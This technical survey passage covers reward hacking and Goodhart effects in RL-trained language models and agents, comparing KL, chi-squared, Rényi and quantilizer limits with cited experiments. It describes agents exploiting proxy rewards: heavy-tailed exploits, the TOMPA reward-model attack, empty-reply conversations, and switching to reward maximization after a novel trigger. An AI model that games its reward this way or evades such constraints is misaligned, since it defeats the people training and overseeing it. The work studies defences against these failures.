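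A quantilizer can multiply the base policy's harm by up to its ceiling. If a chatbot gives a disastrous answer once in a million times and people ask it ten million questions a day, the base policy causes about 10 disasters a day. A quantilizer with a ceiling of 148 could cause up to 1,480. The bound is nearly useless when harmful outputs are common, as with the reward models that preferred wrong programs. If half of the base policy's answers are harmful, a ceiling of 2 allows a policy that gives only harmful ones.

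### Five nats and a one-in-a-million exploit

The limits differ most for rare outputs, such as an exploit with a base probability of one in a million when each method has a budget of 5 nats.

With only a cap on KL, the policy that gives the exploit most often raises its probability to a and shrinks all other probabilities by a common factor. The value of a solves

a · log(a/10⁻⁶) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − 10⁻⁶)) = 5.

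At a = 0.41, the two terms are 0.41 × 12.92 = 5.30 and 0.59 × (−0.53) = −0.31, which add up to 4.99. So the cap permits a policy that gives the exploit about 41% of the time.

For best-of-n, setting log n − (n−1)/n equal to 5 gives n ≈ 402, so the exploit appears at most 402 times in a million, or 0.04% of the time. For a quantilizer, setting log(1/q) equal to 5 gives q = e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0067, so the exploit appears at most 148 times in a million, or 0.015% of the time.

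These are worst cases, and training under a KL cap may never find the exploit. But the cap allows a policy that produces the exploit 2,800 times as often as the quantilizer can.

### Making large ratios expensive

The chi-squared divergence is the average squared deviation of the density ratio from 1:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E₀[(π/π₀ − 1)²].

It limits how far optimization can shift the average error. Let μ and σ be the mean and the ordinary standard deviation of the error X under the base policy. Since π/π₀ − 1 averages zero under the base policy, subtracting μ from X changes nothing:

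E_π[X] − μ = E₀[(π/π₀ − 1) · (X − μ)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, so

E_π[X] − μ ≤ σ√χ².

This bound needs only a finite variance. The similar square-root bound for a KL budget instead uses the scale of normal-like tails, which is 1.88 in the example with exploits, compared with a standard deviation of 0.22. At λ = 1 in that example, the tilted policy has a χ² of 0.22, so the average error rose by at most 0.10. Proxy reward rose by 0.14, so true reward rose by at least 0.04. The KL bound allowed the error to rise by 0.75, which is too much to guarantee any gain in true reward.

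Rare, enormous errors no longer come cheap. In the power-law construction that defeated the KL budget, errors above t have a base probability of 1/t³, and the new policy raises it to c/t. The χ² divergence is then about

(c/t)² / (1/t³) = c²t,

which grows without limit as t rises. With c = 10, going from t = 100 to t = 1,000,000 lowers the KL divergence from 1.06 to 0.0003 nats but raises χ² from 10,000 to 100 million. Under a fixed χ² budget, exploits above t can have a probability of at most about √(χ²/t³). They add about 1.5√(χ²/t) to the average error, which shrinks as the exploits become rarer and larger.

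Assuming only a finite variance makes the bound looser. χ² is never smaller than e^K − 1, where K is the policy's KL divergence, so for a policy 5 nats from the base policy the bound is at least 12σ. For errors with normal-like tails, the square-root bound at 5 nats is 3.2 times their scale. When V and X are independent standard normals, tilting raises true reward by λ at every budget. The square-root bound guarantees a gain of 0.59λ, while the χ² bound guarantees 2λ − √(exp(2λ²) − 1), which falls back to zero at 0.63 nats.

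### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same inequality to bound true reward directly. Their only assumption about the proxy is that it has a positive correlation ρ with true reward on the base policy's outputs. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong on outputs that the base policy rarely produces. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with lower true reward than the base policy. This excludes proxies that were bad to begin with, such as true reward with its sign reversed.

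Their Theorem 5.1 covers every policy that produces only outputs the base policy could produce:

(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in U)/σ_U − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ].

Here σ_V and σ_U are standard deviations under the base policy. For agents, χ² compares occupancy measures. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, this is the same as comparing the distributions of answers.

The proof first rescales the true and proxy rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, giving Z_V and Z_U respectively. Z_U − ρZ_V is then the error in the best linear prediction of the proxy from the true reward, and its variance is 1 − ρ². By Cauchy–Schwarz, optimization can raise the mean of this error by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). The rest of the proxy gain must come from ρZ_V, and dividing by ρ gives the theorem.

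In the example with exploits, ρ is 0.77, and the theorem gives these guarantees for the tilted policies:

| λ | KL (nats) | χ² | Gain in proxy reward | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 | at least 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 2.3 | 0.40 | at least 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 17.6 | 0.75 | at least −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 2.66 | 104 | 1.12 | at least −1.26 | −1.11 |

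The guarantee is highest near λ = 2, and true reward peaks at λ = 1.93, so a developer who maximized the guarantee would choose nearly the best λ. The bound is unusually tight here because a single kind of output accounts for most of the disagreement between the rewards.

Maximizing the guarantee means maximizing proxy reward minus σ_U√(1 − ρ²) times √χ². The theorem therefore gives a penalty weight, which KL theory doesn't. But to estimate ρ, the developer needs true rewards for a sample of the base policy's outputs, and a sample of a hundred will probably contain no exploit. If it contains none, the two rewards agree on the whole sample, the estimate of ρ is 1, and the resulting weight is zero. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always gives the exploit.

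Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the guarantee never exceeds (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ times √χ², which is 0.27√χ² for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.87√χ² for 0.99. (They describe the guarantee as decreasing in the correlation, but this factor increases with it.) They also prove that, for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are cases in which some policy improves both rewards but the guarantee is never above zero.

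In their construction for a correlation of 0.5, two thirds of prompts have a good answer, with V = 1 and U = 1, and a bad one, with V = −1 and U = 0. The base policy gives each answer half the time. The other prompts have only one possible answer, with V = 0 and U = −1. Always giving the good answer raises true reward from 0 to 0.67, but the theorem guarantees only that it won't fall by more than 0.49.

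The proxy ranks the answers to each prompt perfectly here. The correlation is only 0.5 because the rewards also differ between prompts, and the chatbot doesn't choose its prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards raises the correlation to 1 without changing any policy's gain, and the theorem then guarantees the full 0.67. Developers who use the theorem for a chatbot should therefore measure the correlation within prompts.

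In 2024, Huang, Zhan and colleagues proposed a χ² limit for learning directly from people's comparisons, using an algorithm that resembles DPO. Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as mainly theoretical and contrast it with their own experiments, in which a χ² penalty gave a chatbot only slightly more true reward than a KL penalty (16.94 versus 16.81; the base policy scored 16.37).

### Between KL and quantilizers

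KL, χ² and the ceiling on the density ratio all belong to one family, the Rényi divergences. For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(π‖π₀) = log E₀[(π/π₀)^α] / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which a quantilizer limits. For a given policy, the divergence never decreases as α rises, so a limit of the same number of nats is at least as strict at a higher order.

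A higher order also allows heavier tails. Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, bounds the average error at order α whenever the average of |X| raised to the power α/(α − 1) is finite. At order 2, this requires a finite variance. As α grows, the required power approaches 1, so a finite mean is enough in the limit. A KL budget, which corresponds to order 1, needs a finite average of exp(tX) for some positive t.

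This section compares the limits at 5 nats, using the one-in-a-million exploit, the power-law error with tail 1/x³, and a normally distributed proxy reward with standard deviation 1.

| Limit | Highest chance of the exploit | Largest rise in average power-law error | Largest rise in normal proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL at most 5 nats | 41% | unlimited | 3.16 |
| Rényi order 2 at most 5 nats (χ² at most 147) | 1.2% | 8.5 | 2.88 |
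| Best of 402 (KL of 5 nats) | 0.04% | 8.5 | 2.97 |
| Density ratio at most 148 | 0.015% | 6.4 | 2.80 |

The last column shows what a developer gives up if the proxy was harmless. The quantilizer gets 11% less proxy reward than exponential tilting. That is a small loss for keeping the power-law error finite, but there is little benefit if the errors were light-tailed.

Zhang and colleagues derive the policy with the most proxy reward under a Rényi limit. It multiplies each output's base probability by

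(U − t)^(1/(α−1))

if U is above a threshold t, and by zero otherwise, then normalizes. The budget determines t. At order 2 the weight rises linearly above the threshold. At very high orders the exponent is close to zero, so all outputs above the threshold get nearly the same weight, as in a quantilizer. As α approaches 1, the rule turns into exponential tilting. The adaptive rule in *Best-of-Tails* uses the same formula with α between 1 and 2.

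Their Theorem 5.2 bounds the rise in average reward in terms of the tail exponent θ, which is below 1 for heavy tails. For a budget of D nats, the limit is

C · ( 2^(1/θ) · (D + c)^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where C is the scale of the tail and c depends on α and θ. The theorem covers some heavy tails but not power laws, which Hölder's inequality can handle.

The constants are also large. At order 2 with θ = 0.5, the paper's conditions make c about 9.1, so the limit is 335C even when the budget is zero and the policy cannot change. For an error with the tail exp(−√x), the theorem's limit on the rise at 5 nats is more than 3,000, while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is 54. The theorem is tighter only for large budgets, because its limit grows like a power of D and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound grows like e^(D/2).

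For best-of-n, Zhang and colleagues show that the Rényi divergence from the base policy is at most log n at every order, so average reward rises by at most order (log n)^(1/θ). They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for such rewards. This is true in the sense that proxy reward can't become arbitrarily large at a fixed n, but true reward can still stop improving. In simulations by Kwa and colleagues, heavy-tailed errors eventually made best-of-n lose its gains, although its density ratio never exceeded n.

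### Training against heavy-tailed scores

Zhang and colleagues also tested Rényi penalties while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chatbot with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. A 0.5-billion-parameter reward model supplied the proxy reward, and a stronger 1.7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model.

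The team made the proxy scores heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to a power κ and keeping its sign. With κ = 8, a score of 1 stays at 1, a score of 2 becomes 256, and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They tested κ values of 1, 6, 8 and 10 and Rényi orders from 1 (KL divergence) to 10, training for up to 1,500 steps.

With the KL penalty and any power above 1, proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy, while gold reward rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and above, gold reward typically rose and then leveled off. This matches the theory, in which a policy can pursue a few enormous scores while incurring only a small KL penalty.

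However, every order had the same penalty weight of 1, which restrains the policy more at higher orders, so part of the difference may come from stronger restraint rather than a better kind of restraint. A larger KL weight might also have prevented the collapse. In a second test, the team added heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards. Gold reward again leveled off, but that test used only orders of 2 and above, so it has no KL runs for comparison.

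The power transformation also preserves the ranking of answers. Best-of-n and quantilizers depend only on the ranking, so they would select the same answers at every κ. The heavy tail in this experiment is a problem only for methods that use the size of the scores.

Another experiment let the chatbot, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, find the extreme scores itself. In this attack, called TOMPA, the chatbot passes the numerical codes of its tokens directly to an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama. The two models have different vocabularies, so the reward model may not receive sensible text, and it doesn't receive the prompt. Under the KL penalty, the target reward model's scores developed a heavier upper tail and kept rising, while a separate reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the tail was lighter and the separate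 score leveled off.

This is evidence that optimization can produce heavier tails in a real reward model, and samples from a base policy might never reveal them. The setting is artificial, though, since a normal system would give the reward model readable text. The gold scores also came from an older reward model scoring strange outputs, so the size of the decline is hard to interpret.

### Bounded and clipped rewards

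Instead of changing the limit, developers can clip the score, replacing every value above a cap B with B. All outputs that reach the cap then tie for the highest score, a case the Rényi solution covers. If the tied outputs have a total base probability of m, a budget of log(1/m) nats is enough for a policy to produce only those outputs, and the optimal policy picks among them in proportion to their base probabilities. As λ grows, exponential tilting approaches the same policy.

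That policy is a quantilizer with q = m. In principle, a developer could therefore train a quantilizer by setting the cap for each prompt at the score that the top fraction q of answers reach, and keeping a small KL penalty. The penalty is needed to break ties, because without it a policy that always gives one particular exploit scores as well as any other policy at the cap. In practice, the developer would have to estimate a separate cap for every prompt, and reinforcement learning may stop far from the optimum.

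In the example with exploits, capping the proxy at 1 makes good outputs and exploits score the same. Under strong optimization with a small penalty, the policy then produces exploits only 1% of the time, and true reward reaches 0.94 at 2.3 nats. Without the cap, tilting never raised true reward above 0.28. With a cap of 1.5, however, exploits outscore good outputs by half a point, and under strong optimization the policy ends up producing only exploits. The cap helps only if it is at or below the level where the proxy stops being reliable.

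A low cap also hides real differences between outputs. Suppose the proxy is exact and true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. If the cap is at the top 1% of scores, optimizing the clipped score can't raise average true reward above about 2.7, however large the budget. Tilting by the unclipped score reaches that level at 3.6 nats, and average true reward keeps rising with a larger budget. The loss is greater when most of the value comes from a few outstanding outputs. If true reward has the tail 1/x³, the top 1% starts at 4.6, and an output worth 5 gets the same clipped score as one worth 1,000.

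Clipping doesn't necessarily give the error a light tail either. The error is U − V, so a cap on U limits the error from above only if V can't become very negative. Clipping also won't help with the reckless trades described earlier, because their scores were never extreme. A ceiling on the density ratio does limit the expected loss from such trades to 1/q times the base policy's, as long as the base policy's expected loss is finite.

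## What changes when an agent acts over many steps?

A chatbot gives one answer and gets one score, but an agent that drives a car, doses insulin or works through a programming task takes many actions, and each one changes the situation for the next. A limit that looks strict at every step can therefore allow a very different outcome, and a limit on actions can fail to capture large changes in the situations those actions lead to.

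### How small limits add up

The probability of a whole run is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the density ratio. The ratio for the run is therefore the product of the ratios at each step, and the KL divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each step.

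Suppose an agent chooses at every step between checking its work and taking a shortcut. The base policy takes the shortcut 50% of the time, and the optimized policy takes it 60% of the time. The KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.02 nats per step, and no action becomes more than 1.2 times as likely.

| Steps | KL (nats) | Largest density ratio | Chance of shortcuts in at least 60% of steps, base policy | Same chance, optimized policy |
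|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 38% | 63% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 83 million | 2.8% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10⁷⁹ | below one in a billion | 51% |

In 100-step tasks, the optimized policy produces an outcome more than half the time that the base policy produces in about 1 task in 35. The extra shortcuts grow in proportion to the number of steps, while random variation grows only with its square root. A fixed limit on KL divergence per step therefore becomes weaker as tasks get longer. To keep the total divergence over a 1,000-step task within 2 nats, the agent could take the shortcut on only about 53% of steps.

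Ceilings on the density ratio also compound. A quantilizer that picks from the top half of its options at every step never makes an action more than twice as likely. But suppose a plan needs 20 particular choices, each of which the base policy makes half the time. The base policy carries out the plan about once in a million tasks, while the quantilizer does so every time if those choices score higher on the proxy. To stay below a ceiling of 148 over 100 steps, the quantilizer could reject only the worst 5% of options at each step. Selecting among finished runs avoids this problem, but the agent would have to run the task many times before acting for real.

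Risk compounds far less when an accident requires only one wrong action. If the base policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a disastrous move at each step, regardless of earlier steps, its risk over 100 steps is about 1%. If each action can be at most twice as likely as under the base policy, the risk stays below 2%. Per-step limits fail mainly when an accident requires a particular combination of many small choices.

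For a language model, each step, or turn, is a long series of tokens. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proves that the KL divergence between two policies over one turn is at most the maximum number of tokens in the turn times the largest divergence per token. A cap of 0.01 nats per token therefore allows up to 10 nats in a 1,000-token turn, and up to 1,000 nats in a task of 100 such turns.

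### Limits on actions and limits on states

The occupancy measure, the share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, is

η(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t),

where the sum runs over all steps t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The policy's average reward is the sum of η(s, a) times the reward for each state and action. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same reward, however they choose their actions.

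Small changes in an agent's actions can greatly change its occupancy measure. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, Laidlaw and colleagues compared an optimized policy with a base policy that usually gave slightly more insulin. The small differences in dose accumulated, and patients under the optimized policy typically had glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty on the divergence between action distributions can't guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their proof uses four states, two of which only set the correlation between the true and proxy rewards. In the third, "working", the true reward is 1 and the proxy reward is −1. In the fourth, "idling", the rewards are reversed and the agent can never leave.

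Suppose γ is 0.99 and the correlation ρ is 0.5. The base policy moves from working to idling in 1% of steps, and the optimized policy in 2%. The average KL divergence per step is 0.0003 nats, but the agent spends a third more time idling. Proxy reward rises by 0.083 standard deviations, and true reward falls by the same amount. If γ is 0.999 and the two rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, true reward again falls by 0.083 standard deviations, but the average KL divergence is ten times smaller, so any fixed penalty weight is too weak once the task is long enough.

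The theorem covers KL, χ² and every similar divergence, but the proof uses an environment chosen after the developers have fixed the penalty. The theorem doesn't rule out a penalty on the total divergence over the task, which is about 0.03 nats in both versions of the example.

The χ² guarantee for correlated proxies applies to occupancy measures, so it does register the extra idling. It allows true reward to fall by up to 0.12 in this example. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper bound. If G is the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations, the change in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

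ρG − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²).

This is the worst case over all true rewards that have correlation ρ with the proxy under the base policy. For the states in the example, it gives −0.083, which equals the actual result. Liu and colleagues train policies to maximize this bound, which still requires knowing ρ, and report better worst-case returns than the earlier χ² method in several simulated environments.

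For a chatbot, KL limits on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. If the state is the text so far, only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the divergences at each token. Their proof assumes a deterministic environment, but the probabilities of random environment responses cancel in the density ratio, so the result also holds for an agent whose state is its whole transcript.

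The two limits differ when the state is a condition of the world that many histories can produce, such as a patient's glucose level. The occupancy KL is then at most the discounted sum of the action KLs, because grouping histories by the state they reach can reduce the measured difference between policies but not increase it. A strict enough limit on the total action KL therefore also limits changes in the states visited. But that total includes changes in behavior that don't affect the states, which can leave too little of the budget for useful changes.

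### Traffic, lockdowns and insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of limit in simulators where the proxy leaves something out:

- *Traffic*: some automated cars share a highway with simulated human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute and the proxy is average speed. Without a limit, an automated car stops on the on-ramp for good, so the highway traffic speeds past while the cars behind it never arrive.
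- *Pandemic*: the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
- *Glucose*: the agent doses insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
- *Tomatoes*: in a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato looks watered.

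In the first three environments, the base policies imitated a standard model of human driving, a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies, and a standard insulin controller, respectively. In the gridworld, the base policy was trained on the true reward and sometimes acted at random.

An occupancy measure is hard to compute, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the density ratio with a second network. They trained this network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's, and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the reward. They tried 7 to 14 penalty weights for each kind of limit, with five training runs per weight. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher is better.

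| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

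The advantage of occupancy limits over action limits varies widely between environments. In the glucose simulator, action limits produced no improvement, while the occupancy χ² limit achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In traffic, the action KL limit achieved 70% of that improvement and the occupancy χ² limit 84%. In the pandemic simulator, every method achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. The best result there, −10.24, came from a KL limit on states alone, so χ² isn't always better than KL.

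The penalty weight mattered more than the type of limit. In traffic, true reward under the action KL limit was −45.7 at a weight of 0.0001 and −1.33 at 0.00025. In the glucose simulator, none of the 21 action penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tried beat the base policy, and the occupancy penalties did so only over a roughly fivefold range of weights. With the occupancy χ² limit, true reward was −50.9 at a weight of 0.025 but fell to −113.3, far worse than the base policy, at 0.05. Under ideal optimization, a very strong penalty would return the agent to the base policy, so this failure must come from training, possibly from errors in the estimated density ratio.

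Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weights by looking at true reward, which a developer usually can't do. The weight recommended by their theorem is σ_U√(1 − ρ²), where σ_U is the standard deviation of the proxy. In traffic, glucose and tomatoes, the best weight for the occupancy χ² limit was 0.2σ_U, which matches the formula at a correlation of ρ = 0.98. In the pandemic simulator it was 0.02σ_U.

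They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia chatbot against a 70-million-parameter reward model, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Without a penalty, true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. KL and χ² penalties did about equally well at their best weights, but the χ² penalty was easier to tune. It beat the base policy at every weight from 0.0008 to 0.08, while the KL penalty did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. In one of the five runs at the best KL weight, GPT-4o-mini preferred the chatbot's answers to the base policy's only 12% of the time. It preferred them 52% to 54% of the time in all five χ² runs.

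Keeping an agent close to a base policy can also hold back real improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) describe this tension in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, and instead restrict which experiences the agent learns from. When the agent receives an unexpected reward, it simulates further training with and without that experience and scores the two resulting policies by its current estimate of their value. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four gridworlds and three robot-control tasks, true performance was close to that of an agent trained on the true reward. The method needs some initial data without exploits, which Opryshko and colleagues obtained for the gridworlds by removing the exploit from the environment.

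### Why the path turns at a boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* traces the downturn to the flat faces that bound the set of possible occupancy measures. It assumes a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts over many steps, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The possible occupancy measures then form a polytope whose corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in a given state. Both rewards are linear on this polytope, so each has a fixed direction of steepest increase.

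For example, suppose an agent can do task A, do task B or wait at each step. The proxy gives 2 points for A, 1 for B and 0 for waiting, while the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. An agent that starts by choosing uniformly at random averages 1 point per step on both rewards. Optimizing the proxy by the most direct path first replaces waiting with A. When the agent no longer waits, it does A two thirds of the time and B one third, and its true reward has risen to 1.33. It is now at an edge of the polytope, where it can increase the proxy only by replacing B with A. As it does so, proxy reward rises to 2 and true reward falls back to 1.

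Suppose a developer knows that the directions of the proxy reward and the true reward differ by at most an angle φ. If the current path makes an angle ψ with the proxy's direction, its angle with the true reward's direction is at most φ + ψ. True reward can fall along the path only if that sum exceeds 90 degrees. The developer can therefore prevent a fall by stopping when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin φ times what it would be in the proxy's own direction.

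In the example, the angle between the rewards is 60 degrees, so the threshold is 87% of the initial rate of gain. The rate drops to 50% at the edge, so the rule stops the agent there, with a true reward of 1.33. But the developer doesn't know which possible reward is the true one. Suppose A is worth 2 points, doing nothing 1 point and B 0 points. This reward also differs from the proxy by 60 degrees, and continuing along the edge would have raised it from 1.33 to 2.

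If the gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, as in steepest ascent, the rule picks the point with the best worst-case true reward. On other paths, the rule still prevents a downturn but may stop at a worse point. If the real angle is larger than the φ the developer assumed, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Developers might estimate φ from expert ratings, and they also need the occupancy measure, which is hard to estimate for large environments.

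Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in gridworlds, random environments with up to 512 states, and tree-shaped environments. They paired random rewards and blended each pair in different proportions to get proxies at a range of angles from the true reward. True reward eventually fell as optimization increased in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Because the rewards were random, this percentage doesn't measure how often a designed proxy will fail. They varied the strength of optimization mainly by changing how much they rewarded randomness in the agent's actions, which is equivalent to changing the weight of a KL penalty with a uniformly random base policy.

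The stopping rule prevented every downturn, but on average it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Therefore, if the proxy is known to be crude, the rule is worth using only when a downturn would be much worse than a large loss of performance.

### A base policy that only imitates

All these limits measure distance from a base policy, so the base policy has to be safe. A language model's base policy imitates what people write, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to an imitation doesn't keep an agent close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitation takes it once in a thousand times because it can't rule the action out. A policy identical to the imitation then has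 zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behavior and gives simpler explanations more weight. Any explanation can be extended with a clause that says to start maximizing reward after some event that has never happened before. The old data can't count against the extended explanation, because it makes the same predictions as the original until the event happens. It gets less weight only because it is longer, and each extra bit halves its weight.

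An agent can therefore wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then switch to a policy that gets nearly the highest possible reward. By the argument in the proof, the switch adds at most about 0.7 nats of KL divergence for each bit needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy. A 20-bit description would add at most about 14 nats, whether ten steps or a million remain. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

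The ideal imitator can't be built, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model whose base version only predicts text. Mixtral played a student in a 256-token conversation, and a second copy, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher's reward was how positive a small sentiment model rated the student's replies. An ordinary per-token KL penalty either stopped the teacher from learning or had no effect once it found a high-reward strategy. They then built a limit into the network, so the teacher's total KL divergence could never exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

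The trained teachers learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to reply with nothing as well, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its KL budget on its first few empty replies. After that, the transcript made further empty replies likely under the base model, so continuing to send them added almost no KL divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it preferred the base model to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

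Ten nats is enough to select one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent was probably further from human behavior than from the model that imitates it. They didn't measure this, and they acknowledge that the experiment tests only part of the theory. It doesn't confirm that high-reward strategies are usually simple, although silence was.

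Cohen and colleagues also made the conversations longer while keeping the total KL budget fixed, which lowered the KL divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low average per token is therefore not reassuring, because an agent can use its whole budget to reach a state where the base model itself continues the bad behavior. They advise developers to track the total KL divergence.

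They propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation assigns to it. If three explanations give an action 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator never takes it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a policy's KL divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a KL budget measured against the imitator also limits divergence from the people.

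Nobody knows how to build a good approximation to this imitator for a large language model. The agent would also need people on hand to answer its questions, though the chance that it asks for help goes to zero over time. Cohen and colleagues expect that such an agent could somewhat outperform people, but that the limit would keep it from reaching the highest levels of performance.

### KL limits on recent language-model agents

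*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent language model training sometimes omits the KL penalty, and cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples. Without the penalty, training does not limit the model's total KL divergence from the base policy. PPO still keeps each update small, but the changes add up over many updates, as they do over the steps of a task and as they did when Gao and colleagues trained without a penalty.

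*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that reward hacking may become more pronounced in long tasks, because a model can exploit the reward through a series of intermediate actions instead of a single shortcut. The paper leaves training over several turns to future work, so its results don't test this prediction.

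## Are agents that optimize only moderately safe from Goodhart effects?

As an agent optimizes a proxy, true reward usually rises before it falls, which suggests that the agent would be safe if it optimized less. Taylor et al. (2016) call designing such an agent the problem of mild optimization. They want an AI system that reaches its goal fairly reliably, using no more effort or ingenuity than the task needs.

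Giving an agent a modest goal isn't enough to limit how hard it optimizes. An agent whose task is to make 1,000 paperclips could still use every resource it can get to make sure that it has made 1,000 and that its sensors work. If its developers add a penalty for side effects, it could put the same effort into keeping bystanders from noticing anything.

Taylor et al. observed that many AI systems were mild optimizers only because they lacked resources and capabilities, a limit that is harder to rely on as AI improves. Some developers limit optimization deliberately. Game designers restrict how far ahead a computer opponent can search to keep games enjoyable, and engineers stop training a network early so that it doesn't overfit. Taylor et al. knew of no general method for limiting optimization in capable agents, partly because it was unclear how to measure how hard a system is optimizing.

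### Satisfied agents can still do extreme things

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2014 that an agent could satisfice, accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Taylor et al. give an example of how this can fail, in which an agent must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and the agent carries out that plan because it meets the requirement. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw.

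A satisficer's safety depends on where its plans come from. Kwa and colleagues note that their threshold model, which keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds t, could describe a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable actions. If the satisficer draws plans from the base policy until one passes, and a fraction p of the base policy's plans would pass, it is a quantilizer with q = p, so the quantilizer's upper bound on density ratios applies to it.

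The threshold theorems also apply to satisficers, so with heavy-tailed errors a more demanding satisficer can end up with less true reward than a lenient one. Satisficing can be weak or very strong optimization, depending on how rarely the base policy meets the standard.

A satisficer that searches in some other order, such as the simplest plan first, has no such limit. Its choice does not depend on the base policy, so the first acceptable plan it finds might be one that the base policy would never produce.

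An agent can avoid maximizing and still stray far from a trusted distribution. The paperclip satisficer doesn't maximize anything, but its KL divergence from ordinary human behavior could be infinite. Exponential tilting stays within a fraction of a nat of the base policy at a small λ, although it exactly maximizes a penalized score. The bounds for KL, χ² and quantilizers all depend on closeness to a trusted distribution, so they don't cover an agent just because it isn't a maximizer.

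### Values instead of a score

Another hopeful argument comes from shard theory, an account of how values form in people and might form in trained AI systems. It treats a value as a bundle of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who values candy reaches for it when she sees it and plans to get some when she is hungry, but she need not have a candy score in her head to maximize.

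Proponents infer that values can be imperfect without causing disaster. A person still likes candy even if the word "candy" stops making her mouth water. Imperfect values are much more dangerous in an agent that searches all possible plans for the one with the highest score, because that plan will probably exploit a flaw in the scoring.

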